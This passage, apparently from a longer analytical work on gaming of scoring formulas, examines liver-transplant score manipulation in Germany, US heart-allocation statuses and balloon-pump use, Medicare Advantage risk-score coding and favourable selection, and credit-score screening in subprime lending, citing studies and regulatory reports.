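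The other 20 programmes used the same formula and also had patients who would die without a liver, but the commission found no systematic manipulation there. So the fact that a score is easy to inflate doesn't mean that everyone will inflate it. The harm was still large, because each patient falsely reported as being on dialysis moved ahead of people across the Eurotransplant area.

Prosecutors charged the former head of transplant surgery at Göttingen with attempted manslaughter in 11 cases and with causing bodily harm resulting in death in three. The regional court acquitted him in May 2015, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the acquittal in 2017. The regional court found that false reports had gone to Eurotransplant, but submitting them was not a crime at the time, and prosecutors could not prove that he had meant any particular patient further down the list to die. Someone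 who loses a place may get the next liver, or may be too ill to survive a transplant anyway. As with the patients whom New York's surgeons turned away, it was very hard to identify whom the manipulation had harmed.

Germany kept the formula and changed who checks the inputs. Hospitals now need a doctor from outside the transplant team to help approve each listing, and the commission inspects every programme at least once every three years. In 2013, parliament made falsifying a patient's data for the waiting list a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Inspectors can check whether a dialysis session took place because it leaves treatment logs and bills, but they could not verify a doctor's opinion from years earlier that a patient's abdomen contained "moderate" fluid.

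Public trust may have suffered too. The number of deceased organ donors in Germany fell from 1,200 in 2011 to 876 in 2013, although it had already begun to fall before the scandal.

### Has MELD become less accurate?

Godfrey and colleagues (2019), in *The decreasing predictive power of MELD in an era of changing etiology of liver disease*, followed about 120,000 Americans on the liver transplant waiting list. MELD's c-statistic for deaths within 90 days fell from 0.80 just after its introduction to 0.70 in 2015, a large drop. By comparison, EuroSCORE continued to rank heart-surgery patients about as well as before, even when it predicted far too many deaths.

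The decline looks like drift in the patient population. Among patients joining the list, hepatitis C became less common, while alcohol-related and fatty liver disease became more common. MELD ranked patients with these two diseases less well than those with hepatitis C. Patients were also older by the end of the study period. These changes could explain the decline without anyone having targeted the score, and the study contains no direct evidence that anyone did.

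Kwong and colleagues replied that these c-statistics conflict with earlier estimates, so the size of the decline is in dispute. The 0.70 figure also looks low compared with the 0.862 that *MELD 3.0* (Kim and colleagues, 2021) later reported for the version of the formula then in use, based on patients who joined the list between 2016 and 2018.

Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers handle transplants. Someone with a score of 38 would probably die within 90 days without a transplant, but often gets a liver within days because of that score. A study that counts this person as a survivor will underestimate the formula's accuracy. The error grows as the network gives livers more strictly to the patients with the highest scores. This can happen with any score that decides who gets treated.

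The network has revised the formula twice. In 2016 it added blood sodium, which tends to be low in patients with dangerous fluid retention. In 2023 it adopted MELD 3.0, which also includes albumin and gives women 1.33 extra points. Women usually have less muscle and therefore less creatinine, so the old formula underestimated how badly their kidneys were working. In Kim and colleagues' data, MELD 3.0 had only a slightly better c-statistic than the previous formula (0.869 versus 0.862), but it moved a net 8.8% of the patients who later died into a higher priority band.

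MELD 3.0 also lowers the cap on creatinine, and the value it assigns to dialysis patients, from 4.0 to 3.0. This reduces the gain from a false report, but the new formula partly offsets the reduction by giving creatinine more weight. For a patient with a creatinine of 1.0 and normal albumin, a false report is still worth 11.14 × ln 3, or about 12 points. The gain is somewhat smaller when albumin is low. The revisions have updated the formula as patients have changed, but preventing false reports still requires checking them.

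### Ranking heart patients by their treatment

American heart allocation has no equivalent of MELD. Before 2018, too many patients with very different risks of death were in the most urgent categories. In December 2016, OPTN's board approved six narrower categories, called statuses, which took effect in October 2018.

Most of the upper heart statuses depend on the treatment a patient is receiving. Patients on ECMO, a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs outside the body, can qualify for status 1. Status 2 includes patients with an intra-aortic balloon pump, which inflates and deflates a balloon inside the body's main artery to help the heart move blood. Patients on high doses of inotropes, drugs that help the heart pump, can qualify for status 3. Status 4 consists mostly of stable patients with a long-term implanted pump (LVAD) and people born with heart defects.

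Treatment is a reasonable measure of urgency because doctors generally reserve the most invasive treatments for the sickest patients. The choice of treatment is therefore evidence of how ill they think the patient is, but it stops being informative if they begin choosing treatments to get patients a higher status.

Commenters warned of this in both rounds of public consultation in 2016, according to *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements* (Carmack, 2023), a briefing to the board. They argued that centres would use balloon pumps to get patients into status 2, and pointed out that a pump is easier to insert than some devices that would earn a lower status.

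OPTN's heart committee responded by tightening the entry criteria. It also considered putting balloon pumps in a lower status, but kept them in status 2 because it found that patients with pumps died about as often as others who would be in that status. However, those patients were treated under the old rules, which did not rank the pump above intensive drug treatment. The death rate was accurate for them, and was weak evidence about who would get a pump once having one brought a higher rank.

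In June 2018, four months before the rules took effect, OPTN's ethics committee also warned that a doctor could raise a patient's priority by stepping up treatment "even in the absence of true medical necessity".

### Balloon pumps after 2018

The share of heart candidates with a balloon pump at the time of transplant rose from 13% before the change to nearly 40% afterwards. Balloon pumps accounted for about 45% of new listings in status 2.

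According to Colvin, Smith and colleagues in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, patients whose only life support was a balloon pump or ECMO received 8.8% of transplants in 2017 and 33.1% in 2019. Heart failure can't have changed that much in two years, so doctors must have changed how they treated it. Parker and colleagues, cited by Carmack, found that fewer candidates were on inotropes in 2019 than in 2017, and suggested that centres had switched to balloon pumps to obtain a higher status.

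The new balloon pump patients were less ill than their status 2 listing indicated. Hanff and colleagues, also cited by Carmack, studied 3,638 candidates listed in status 2 between 2018 and 2021, 46% of whom had qualified with a balloon pump. The pump patients died less often while waiting than candidates with the other status 2 devices, at a rate closer to that of status 3. OPTN's three-year monitoring report reached the same conclusion.

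Choosing a pump over a drug brings a very large reward. In Hanff's study, half of the status 2 candidates received a new heart within six days, and 82% received one within 28 days.

More and more patients moved into the top statuses. Colvin and colleagues give these shares of adult candidates:

| Status | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2% | 9.3% |
| 2 | 20.2% | 31.0% |
| 3 | 11.7% | 7.2% |
| 4 | 31.9% | 25.8% |

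By 2024, status 2 accounted for 54.9% of adult transplants. Transplants from status 4 fell from 737 in 2020 to 490 in 2024, even though total transplants rose. Colvin and colleagues worry that patients with implanted pumps or congenital heart disease may be waiting too long, and note that status 2 is starting to resemble the overcrowded categories that the 2018 rules replaced.

Unlike an invented dialysis session, a balloon pump is really there. The Göttingen doctors had to make false statements, which inspectors could compare with the hospital's records. With a balloon pump, the record is accurate, and the doctor may honestly believe that the pump is a good treatment. The manipulation cost is the trouble of inserting the pump, and much of it falls on the patient, who has a tube in an artery.

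| Input | How a centre can raise priority | What an inspector could find |
|---|---|---|
| Bilirubin or INR | Tamper with a blood sample | A mismatch with other blood tests |
| Dialysis | Report sessions that never happened | No treatment log or bill |
| Fluid in the abdomen | Grade it generously | Very little |
| Balloon pump | Insert one | An accurate record |

In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is partly causal Goodhart. Doctors insert a pump because a patient is very ill, but the pump doesn't raise the patient's risk of dying and is meant to lower it.

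### Fewer deaths on the waiting list

Defenders of the 2018 rules can point to fewer deaths on the waiting list. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival amongst non-extracorporeal membrane oxygenation high-urgency heart transplant recipients* (2026) compares high-urgency, non-ECMO candidates before and after the change. The share who died or became too ill for a transplant fell from 19% to 7%, while the share who had a balloon pump when they joined the list rose from 15% to 33%.

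Some of this improvement is probably real, because fewer of the sickest patients will die waiting if they get hearts within days. But the two groups were not equally ill. The share of patients on a ventilator when they joined the list fell from 7% to 2%, and a high-urgency group that takes in healthier people will have a lower death rate even if nobody's care improves.

The death rate among all adults on the list avoids most of this problem, because moving a patient from status 3 to status 2 doesn't change it. It fell from 14.9 per 100 patient-years in 2013 to 8.7 in 2019 and 8.4 in 2024. (One hundred patient-years is 100 people waiting for a year, or 200 for six months.) Nearly all of the drop had happened by 2019, the first full year of the new rules, and some of it must have come before them.

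The supply of hearts also grew. The number of adult heart transplants nearly doubled between 2013 and 2024, and Colvin and colleagues mention the growing use of hearts from donors with hepatitis C and from donors whose hearts had stopped beating. The 2018 rules probably helped, but the figures don't show by how much.

Some doctors argued to OPTN that pump patients die less often because the pump works. This could well be true, and death rates alone can't rule it out, but it isn't a strong case for keeping those patients in status 2. The statuses are meant to reflect the risk of dying while waiting, and a patient whose pump has lowered that risk has less need to go ahead of others. The best reply would be that a balloon pump is a short-term device, so it can't keep these patients safe for long. That may justify some extra priority, but hardly for a patient who could have managed on drugs.

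### The 2023 repair

OPTN's committee first considered moving all balloon pumps to status 3. It decided against this because some patients really need one urgently, and the pump is relatively cheap and quick to insert. In December 2023 the board instead approved a rule under which a centre must show that drugs were not enough. Within the seven days before the pump goes in, the centre must have given the patient either one inotrope at a high dose or two at lower doses. Within a single 24-hour period of those seven days, the patient must also have had all of these:

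- systolic blood pressure below 90
- a cardiac index (blood pumped per minute, adjusted for body size) below 2.0
- a wedge pressure, which rises when blood backs up from the left side of the heart, above 15

If the centre could not get these measurements, the patient can qualify with one sign of an emergency, such as CPR or a systolic pressure below 70, in the 24 hours before the pump went in. The approval lasts 14 days. To renew it, the centre normally has to try taking the patient off the pump while continuing the drugs, and show that this failed. After doctors objected that inotropes can cause dangerous heart rhythms, the committee added another way to renew for patients who develop one of these rhythms.

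So the treatment alone is no longer enough to prove urgency, and the rule also requires measurements that a doctor can't set at will. The centre still has some control over how long a patient is on the drugs before the pump goes in. Several commenters asked OPTN to specify this period, but the committee declined, to leave room for medical judgement. A centre that wanted the pump all along could therefore try the drugs only briefly, though it would still need the low readings.

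Carmack's briefing also estimates how many of the 2,206 balloon-pump listings in status 2 between October 2018 and October 2021 would have failed the new test. In one set of forms, only 370 had evidence that the centre had tried inotropes, so 83% would have failed. In another set, 765 had evidence of suitable drugs and measurements, so 65% would have failed.

These figures probably overstate how many patients did not need a pump. The status 2 form had no question about inotropes at the time, so some centres may have tried them without reporting it. Some patients might also have qualified through the emergency route. But even the lower estimate is nearly two-thirds, and missing documentation would have to be widespread to account for it. The figures also can't be used to predict how far listings will fall, because centres can now try drugs first and document the result.

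Of the 251 OPTN members who rated the proposal, 53% supported it and 12% opposed it. Transplant hospitals were the least enthusiastic group.

The rule then took 21 months to come into force. OPTN (2025) attributes the delay to federal review of the new data forms that the rule required. Hospitals had changed their use of pumps within about a year of the 2018 rules, but the repair to those rules took effect only on 17 September 2025, almost seven years after them.

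### Other devices and exceptions

By then, many centres had switched to the Impella, a small pump on a catheter that sits inside the heart. Impellas supported 1,103 adult recipients in 2024, more than a quarter of the total. The number supported by balloon pumps peaked at 952 in 2021 and fell to 791 in 2024, before the new rule could have affected it. The Impella's growth partly reflects changes in how devices were recorded, since OPTN's database only began to list it in 2021 and added one of its main models in 2023. *The changing landscape of temporary mechanical circulatory support* (2026) nonetheless describes a dramatic increase between 2019 and 2024. Survival 90 days after transplant hardly changed, from 95% to 94.8%.

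The committee had anticipated that centres might switch devices, so its new test covers balloon pumps and other pumps that doctors insert through a blood vessel. It left out artificial hearts and other devices that require major surgery, because it thought the operations too invasive for anyone to perform just to gain priority.

An earlier OPTN rule suggests that when only some routes become harder, use of the others may rise. In October 2022, OPTN tightened several criteria that let patients with implanted pumps stay in status 3. *Amend Adult Heart Status Extension Requirements Two-Year Monitoring Report* (Kian and Lindblad, 2025) compared the two years before the change with the two years after. Requests to extend a listing because of a blood clot in the pump fell from 699 to 3, while requests because of redness around an infected device rose from 339 to 514.

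Blood-clot requests fell partly because each extension now lasts 90 days rather than 14, so the number of patients is a better measure. Patients waiting with a blood clot in the pump fell from 75 to 13, while those waiting with redness rose from 68 to 135. Some of this may be substitution, but the rule also changed the definition of redness, and the report doesn't track individual patients between the two categories. Extension requests across all the rule's criteria still fell by 43%, so any substitution did not cancel out the rule's effect.

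If a patient doesn't qualify for a status, the centre can also ask a regional board of doctors for an exception. One aim of the 2018 rules was to make exceptions less common, but they became more common. Golbus, Ahn and colleagues (2022) found in *Increase in Exception and Extension Requests for Higher-Urgency Patients* that exceptions accounted for 10.4% of transplants in the old top category and 38.5% of those in the new statuses 1 to 3.

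Exceptions are needed because no short list of criteria can cover every patient. But the boards approve most requests, and they review them only after the exceptions take effect. A patient can therefore receive a heart under an exception that the board later denies. The boards handle between 800 and 3,900 forms a month, most of them exception requests. In late 2025 the committee began work on a reform, which may include a single national board and review before exceptions take effect.

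No results seem to have been published yet on how the 2025 repair has affected balloon-pump or Impella listings. The committee expected exception requests to rise at first and then fall. They could stay high, though, because a patient who has a pump but fails the new test for status 2 has no direct route into status 3, so the centre may have to request an exception to get there.

Patients with long-term implanted pumps lost a lot of priority under the 2018 rules. *Potential Impact of the OPTN Status Escalation Policy* (Ahn, Attia and colleagues, 2026) describes a new OPTN-approved policy under which stable patients will move up to status 3 after six years with the pump and status 2 after eight. Time since an operation is very hard to manipulate. A centre would have to falsify the date of the surgery, and it seems very unlikely that one would implant a pump today to gain priority in six years.

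## Medicare Advantage: payment by diagnosis score

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Members can stay in traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service, or join a private Medicare Advantage plan, which receives a fixed amount for each member. That amount is higher for members with higher diagnosis scores. About 35 million people, 55% of those eligible, were in private plans in 2025.

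If Medicare paid the same amount for every member, insurers would profit most by attracting healthy people. Medicare therefore uses a published formula that pays more for members whose records show more illness. Insurers can profit from this formula by recording more diagnoses. They can also profit without changing any of its inputs, by enrolling people whose care costs less than their scores predict.

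### What one diagnosis is worth

CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, adds up points for a member's age, sex and diagnoses, then calculates:

payment = base rate × risk score

The base rate comes mainly from the plan's bid, its estimate of what an average member will cost. A score of 1 means a person is expected to cost as much as the average person in traditional Medicare. CMS sets the weights by comparing the diagnoses of people in traditional Medicare with what their care costs the following year.

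The current version, V28, has 115 groups of diagnoses. It is far longer than CURB65, but anyone can look up the weights and do the sum. CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2024 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2023) gives these for a woman who lives at home, qualified for Medicare by age and is not on Medicaid, the insurance programme for people with low incomes:

| Item | Points |
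|---|---|
| Woman aged 75 to 79 | 0.465 |
| Diabetes | 0.166 |
| Heart failure | 0.360 |
| Diabetes and heart failure together | 0.112 |
| Total | 1.103 |

Without the heart failure, her total would be 0.631. The diagnosis adds 0.472, which includes its own points and those for the combination. CMS then divides the score by 1.015 (the 2024 figure for this model) to keep the average in traditional Medicare at 1, and takes off 5.9% because private plans record diagnoses more heavily. These adjustments reduce the diagnosis's contribution to 0.438. At a base rate of $1,100 a month, which is close to recent bids, the diagnosis adds about $480 a month, or $5,800 a year, to the plan's payment.

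The plan receives this money whether the enrollee spends a month in hospital or needs no treatment. CMS describes the weights as predictors of relative cost, which need to be accurate only on average.

The formula also adds points for having many conditions, starting at the fifth. Going from nine conditions to ten adds 0.284, or about $3,500 a year at the same base rate, on top of the tenth condition's own weight. As with the logistic EuroSCORE, an extra entry can raise the score more for someone who already has several.

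CMS gets ages from its own records, but the insurer submits the diagnoses. Each diagnosis must come from a hospital stay or a face-to-face visit (video counts), and the patient's medical record must support it. Some diagnoses are hard to inflate. Moving a member from stage 3 to stage 4 kidney disease raises the weight from 0.127 to 0.514, but the stage depends on a measurement of how well the kidneys filter blood. Other diagnoses depend more on the doctor's judgement.

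### Recording more diagnoses

*Coding intensity* is the tendency of private plans to record more diagnoses than traditional Medicare would for the same people. Doctors in traditional Medicare have less reason to record every diagnosis, because diagnoses don't affect most of their payments. Recorded illness rose in New York when hospitals' published death rates came to depend on it, and in Medicare Advantage the plans' payments depend on it.

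Members of the two systems may differ in health, so comparing their average scores can't measure the effect. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, instead tracked the average score of everyone on Medicare in a county. When people move from traditional Medicare to private plans, that average should stay the same unless the move changes how doctors record their illnesses. The average rose as private enrolment grew. They estimated that private members' scores were 6% to 16% higher than they would have been in traditional Medicare. Scores rose most at insurers with close ties to doctors, such as those that doctors own, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Upcoding inflates Medicare costs in excess of 2 billion* (2015).

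This estimate doesn't show how many of the extra diagnoses were false. Some insurers submit fraudulent ones, but others find real illnesses that doctors in traditional Medicare never wrote down. One commenter on V28 suggested CMS encourage those doctors to screen and treat people as often as private plans do.

Even accurate extra diagnoses can make the formula overpay, because CMS sets its weights using data from traditional Medicare. Suppose doctors there record heart failure in 10 of every 100 people, and each of the ten costs $5,000 more than a similar person without it. The formula then pays an extra $5,000 for each diagnosis. If a private plan looks harder and finds 15 cases among 100 similar people, the additional five are likely to be milder than the cases used to set the weight. If they cost only $1,000 extra each, the government pays an extra $75,000 for patients who cost an extra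 $55,000.

### Enrolling people who cost less than their score

Before 2004, payments depended almost entirely on facts such as age, sex and disability, which explained only about 1% of the variation in people's costs. Plans had to accept everyone who applied, but they still ended up with healthier members. Studies from the time found that people who switched to private plans had cost 20% to 37% less than similar people who stayed in traditional Medicare.

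In 2004 CMS began to phase in a payment formula with about 70 groups of diagnoses. It explained 11% of the variation in spending, much more than the previous formula, but insurers can probably predict at least 20% to 25%.

Brown, Duggan and colleagues (2014), in *How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?*, show how a more accurate formula can fail to save money. Their example has three equally common kinds of people (here with costs in thousands of dollars):

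| Member | Cost | Payment by average | Payment by diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Cancer in remission | 6 | 8 | 9.5 |
| Cancer, on chemotherapy | 13 | 8 | 9.5 |

If the government pays the overall average for everyone, an insurer profits most by attracting healthy people, and the government overpays by 3 for each. If the government pays by diagnosis, healthy people bring no profit, so the insurer looks for cancer patients in remission, and the overpayment rises to 3.5 per patient. The insurer may still earn less than it would under average payment, because these patients are harder to find.

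The result depends on how much costs vary among people with the same score. If the two kinds of cancer patient cost 7 and 12 instead, paying by diagnosis reduces the overpayment to 2.5. In real Medicare data, costs vary more among people with higher scores, so insurers have more to gain from picking the lower-cost patients among the sick.

Brown and colleagues tested for this using a national survey linked to Medicare records from 1994 to 2006. Among people who had spent a full year in traditional Medicare, they compared those who switched to a private plan the next year with those who stayed. Private plans had no part in recording the diagnoses from that first year, so the comparison separates selection from coding intensity.

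Before 2004, switchers cost $2,847 a year less than stayers, and this gap hardly changed under the new formula. But switchers' scores rose by 0.106 relative to stayers', closing about a third of the earlier gap in scores. Private plans were therefore attracting people with more diagnoses who were no more expensive overall. The new switchers cost over $1,200 less than earlier switchers with the same scores.

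The researchers also applied the new formula to people who switched before 2004, when it had no effect on payments, and found that it would have predicted their costs about right. The error appeared only after CMS started paying by the formula.

It's less clear how plans attracted these people. The score grouped breast, prostate and colorectal cancer together, although breast cancer costs about $1,900 a year less to treat than prostate cancer. After 2004, women in this group became more likely to join private plans, but men did not. Hispanic people with heart failure cost about $3,500 a year less than the payment for them, and an insurer could aim its advertising at such a group. Some selection may happen without deliberate effort, because private plans' sicker members were less satisfied than their healthier ones and more likely to return to traditional Medicare.

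Private plans did not report their members' costs, so Brown and colleagues used deaths to estimate the overpayment. Whether someone died in a given year explained 15% of the variation in costs in traditional Medicare, more than the risk score did, and deaths could serve as a held-out measure because insurers weren't paid on them. Even before 2004, private plan members died less often than others with the same score, and the difference then grew by about 0.6 percentage points. If deaths are associated with the same costs in private plans as in traditional Medicare, that increase corresponds to an extra overpayment of about $317 per member a year.

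That estimate leaves out general increases in payment rates around the same time. Including them brings the total to between $736 and $988. One study found less selection in 2007 and 2008 than in the years just before, while another found about the same amount.

In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, favourable selection turns regressional error into adversarial error, because insurers gain from seeking out people whose scores are too high. If the formula scores one person too high and another too low, the errors cancel only when both join the same plan.

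### How much Medicare overpays

The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, projects in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) that the government will pay private plans $615 billion in 2026. That is $76 billion, or 14%, more than the same people would cost in traditional Medicare. Selection accounts for about 11 percentage points of the difference, or $57 billion. Coding accounts for about 4 points, or $22 billion, even after the 5.9% cut to scores. Without these two effects, private plans would cost slightly less than traditional Medicare.

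These are projections from older data (2023 for selection and 2024 for coding), and they can change a lot. MedPAC first estimated the excess for 2025 at 20% and now estimates it at 17%, mainly because newer data lowered its coding estimate.

Plans have a good case that they deliver care more cheaply than traditional Medicare. Their 2026 bids imply that they will spend 18% less on members' medical care. They use much of the extra money for benefits such as dental care and lower charges. MedPAC accepts both points and says that the $76 billion is not a measure of profit. However, taxpayers and people in traditional Medicare help pay for benefits that only plan members receive. The higher payments will add about $175 to each person's Medicare premiums for 2026.

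The size of the overpayment is also disputed. In September 2026, MedPAC's chair, Amol Navathe, defended the estimates at a conference of the Better Medicare Alliance, an insurer lobby group (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *MedPAC chair defends Medicare Advantage overpayment analysis at insurer lobby event*).

MedPAC's March report includes a check on the $76 billion total for selection and coding. If neither had any effect, the bids would mean that plans cut medical spending by 28%. Allowing for both lowers that figure to 18%, much closer to the 12% to 16% found in three recent studies. The studies have limits, including small, unrepresentative samples in two of them. They are good evidence that the two effects are large, but they can't confirm the exact total.

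### Cutting every score

The law requires CMS to reduce private plan members' scores by at least 5.9% to offset heavier coding. CMS could reduce them further but never has. MedPAC expects heavier coding to raise scores by about 10% in 2026, so the reduction offsets more than half of that increase.

The 5.9% cut to scores does little to discourage coding, though, because each extra diagnosis still adds 94.1% as much to the payment as it would without the cut. The cut is also the same for all insurers, even though their coding practices differ widely. A plan that records diagnoses as traditional Medicare does ends up with scores 5.9% too low, while one that inflates its scores by 20% still ends up about 13% too high.

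In 2024, 16% of Medicare Advantage members were in plans whose extra coding was smaller than the cut, while eight insurers' coding averaged more than 20% above traditional Medicare. Insurers that code heavily can use the extra money to offer better benefits and attract members from plans that code less.

Since 2016, MedPAC has recommended that Congress change which diagnoses go into the score before setting the cut. CMS would use two years of diagnoses instead of one, so that a long-term illness would still count if a doctor in traditional Medicare failed to record it one year. It would ignore diagnoses from health risk assessments, check-ups that ask about a member's health and risks. The cut would then have to cover all of the remaining difference in coding between Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare.

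### V28: dropping and flattening diagnoses

Geruso suggested in 2015 that payment formulas should give less weight to the conditions that are easiest to manipulate. CMS did this in V28, which it phased in from 2024 to 2026. It looked for conditions that private plans recorded much more often than traditional Medicare, and asked doctors whether the diagnoses left too much to discretion. These are the main changes:

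| Condition | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Same weight for three levels of severity | A urine test could raise the level without affecting treatment |
| Heart failure | Same weight for three of the less severe groups | CMS wanted to study how plans would use the new groups |
| Malnutrition | Dropped | Private plans recorded mild cases much more often, but severe cases less often |
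| Angina | Dropped, except for unstable angina | A patient with only chest pain may get the diagnosis |
| Leg pain from narrowed arteries | Dropped | Some patients don't know they have the condition until someone screens them |

The malnutrition figures are fairly strong evidence of discretionary coding. If private plans had more malnourished members or looked harder for them, one would expect more cases of severe malnutrition too.

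V28 also made many ordinary clinical updates. It cut the number of diagnosis codes that count towards payment from 9,797 to 7,770, but the review of discretionary conditions accounted for only 75 of the codes removed.

When several diagnoses have the same weight, moving someone from one to another no longer raises the score, but adding the first one still does. Recording diabetes in someone without the diagnosis, for example, adds 0.166. V28 can also create new boundaries between diagnoses. It stopped paying for mild depression but adds 0.299 for moderate or severe depression, so a doctor now has a reason to choose "moderate" in a borderline case.

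Many commenters, including insurers, doctors and patient groups, objected to V28. Some expected diabetes to go undetected for longer. Others said dropping a condition would make the formula less accurate, and one argued that people with angina cost more than twice as much as a typical Medicare member. CMS replied that the weights on other conditions and on age would rise to cover the costs, and that the new model predicts costs better overall. But the new model also uses newer data, so its better predictions don't show that dropping the conditions was harmless.

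V28 had a large effect on coding. MedPAC estimates that it reduced the excess in private plans' scores by 2.9 percentage points in each of the three years. Total payments to the plans went from 21% above traditional Medicare levels in 2023 to a projected 14% above in 2026. Scores under the old formula had also begun to grow more slowly, so V28 may not be the only cause.

Plans responded by lowering their bids, which kept the payments they receive for extra benefits at a record $222 per member a month. The average member therefore does not seem to have lost out, although members in some local markets may have done worse. We can't tell from these averages whether doctors now diagnose diabetes later.

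### Audits

CMS and the health department's inspector general can compare submitted diagnoses with medical records. In September 2026 the inspector general published audits of UnitedHealthcare of Wisconsin and HumanaChoice, plans run by the two largest Medicare Advantage insurers. According to *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026), the audits found that both plans had often exaggerated how ill their members were, and that together they had overcharged the government by almost $180 million over two years, starting in 2020.

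That's a lot for two plans, but very little compared with the $22 billion that MedPAC attributes to coding in 2026 alone. Audits have been limited so far, and these findings came more than four years after the payments. Recovering the money could still deter false codes if insurers came to expect it.

More audits would help with diagnoses that the records don't support, but not with accurate diagnoses of mild illness. They also can't reduce selection, which accounts for the larger part of the overpayment, because the codes may all be correct.

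Repairing the formula is also difficult because changes that reduce selection can encourage more coding, and changes that reduce coding can encourage more selection. CMS added diagnoses in 2004 to make selection less profitable, which gave insurers a reason to record more of them. V28 removed some of the diagnoses that were easiest for insurers to add. If those diagnoses carried information that the remaining ones lack, the formula will make larger errors for some people, and insurers will have more to gain by choosing whom to attract. It's too early to tell whether this has happened, because MedPAC's estimate for selection uses data from 2023, the year before V28 began.

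## Credit scores in mortgage and consumer lending

A credit score ranks people by how likely they are to fall behind on their debts. Lenders use it to decide who gets a loan and at what interest rate, so a higher score can be worth a lot of money to borrowers and to anyone paid to arrange loans. Credit scores have remained fairly reliable under this pressure, but lenders, bank staff and borrowers have all found ways to make loans look safer than they are.

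The best-known American credit score is FICO, which the company Fair Isaac introduced in 1989. It uses a person's credit record, which three private credit bureaus compile from lenders' reports, and ignores income and savings. A higher score means a lower chance of trouble, from one missed payment to bankruptcy, over the next two years.

FICO discloses the kinds of input to its score but keeps the full formula secret, so the score is much less transparent than CURB65 or MELD. The company's consumer website, which includes myFICO's *How do authorized user accounts impact the FICO Score?*, lists five kinds of input: payment history, amount of debt, length of credit history, mix of credit types and new credit. FICO (2025) also lists the reasons that can accompany a score, such as a payment history too new to rate.

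Federal Reserve staff have built an imitation credit score that shows more clearly how such scores work. Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010) explain in *Credit Where None is Due?* that it has separate formulas for people with at most two accounts, people with a serious problem such as a bankruptcy or a payment 90 days late, and everyone else. A statistical procedure chose the inputs from 312 candidates, such as the age of the oldest account, and set the points for each range of values. The formulas predict whether someone will fall at least 90 days behind on any account over 18 months. The final score is a percentile, so a quarter of people score 25 or less.

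### Lenders stop checking what the score leaves out

A lender can learn things that aren't in the credit record. An interview might reveal that an applicant is about to lose their job, or a closer look at the paperwork might show that someone has overvalued the house. These checks take time, and a lender has less reason to do them if it will soon sell the loan. In *securitization*, lenders sell loans to investors, who see the credit score and the loan's terms but not what a loan officer learned in conversation. In the American market for subprime mortgages, which go mostly to people with weak credit records, lenders securitized about 30% of new loans in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006.

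Suppose 100 people with the same score apply for a loan, and 15 of them would default. If the lender interviews them and rejects ten of the 15, five of the remaining 90 default, or 5.6%. A model fitted to those loans will predict 5.6% for people with this score. If the lender then stops interviewing, the default rate becomes 15%, although the applicants and their scores haven't changed.

In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) looked for this effect in subprime mortgages. They fitted a model to loans made from 1997 to 2000, using the FICO score, the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, and the loan's terms. They then used it to predict what share of later loans would default within two years. For loans made in 2004, the model predicted about 6%, but the actual share was 13.9%.

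Falling house prices can't explain that error, because national prices were still higher two years after those loans than when lenders made them. Prices did matter for loans made in 2005 and 2006. To see how much, Rajan and colleagues refitted the model each year on all the earlier loans, then added the actual change in house prices over the following two years, which no forecaster could have known. The table shows by how many percentage points the default rate exceeded the prediction:

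| Model | Loans made in 2005 | Loans made in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted once, on loans from 1997 to 2000 | 14.7 | 25.5 |
| Refitted each year | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| Refitted each year, with later house prices | 4.9 | 6.1 |

Refitting helped a lot but always lagged behind the change in lending. The original model also became worse at predicting which loans would default. By a rough measure, it explained 7% of the pattern of defaults in the period used to fit it, 3% for loans made in 2001 and 1% for loans made in 2006. Recalibrating the overall level of its predictions would not have been enough here, though it would have fixed most of EuroSCORE's problem.

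The evidence that lenders had stopped checking is indirect, because nobody recorded what they asked applicants. In 1997 the FICO score and the relative size of the loan explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates, so lenders must have set rates mostly on other grounds. By 2006 the two explained almost 50%. From 2003 the default model's errors were also larger for *low-documentation* loans, where the borrower gives no proof of income and a lender's own checks matter more. As a control, Rajan and colleagues used earlier loans to predict defaults on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, before securitization took off. The average error was close to zero.

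The model seems to have failed even though its main input, the FICO score, was accurate. If borrowers had temporarily inflated their scores, those scores should have fallen soon after they got their loans. Such falls were more common among borrowers with high scores, whereas the model's errors were largest for those with low scores. Its accuracy had depended on checks that lenders made outside the formula.

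### Loans on either side of 620

In the mid-1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, advised particular caution with borrowers whose FICO scores were below 620. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) used this cutoff in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* to study how selling loans affects lenders. People with scores of 619 and 621 are almost equally risky, so if lenders treat them alike, their loans should default at almost the same rate.

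The data covered more than a million securitized subprime home loans made from 2001 to 2006. There were about twice as many low-documentation loans just above a credit score of 620 as just below it. The loans just above the cutoff defaulted 10% to 25% more often within two years (about 0.5 to 1 percentage points more, on an average of 5%), although they should have been very slightly safer. Keys and colleagues argued that investors preferred loans above 620, so lenders expected to sell them more easily and checked the borrowers less carefully. Loans with full documentation showed a similar jump in numbers at a score of 600, but no significant difference in defaults. This fits their explanation, because proof of income leaves less for a lender to discover.

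Bubb and Kaufman's *Securitization and Moral Hazard* offers a different explanation for the same jump. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had told lenders to examine applicants below 620 more thoroughly, and their widely used software for assessing applications applied the same cutoff. Lenders would therefore check less carefully above 620 even if they planned to keep every loan.

A simple model shows why a cutoff can make sense for the lender. Let x be the share of people with a given score who would repay, c the cost of investigating one applicant as a fraction of the loan, and s the chance that an investigation exposes someone who would default. Assume that a default loses the whole loan. Investigating saves (1 − x)s on average, so it is worthwhile only if

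(1 − x)s > c, or x < 1 − c/s

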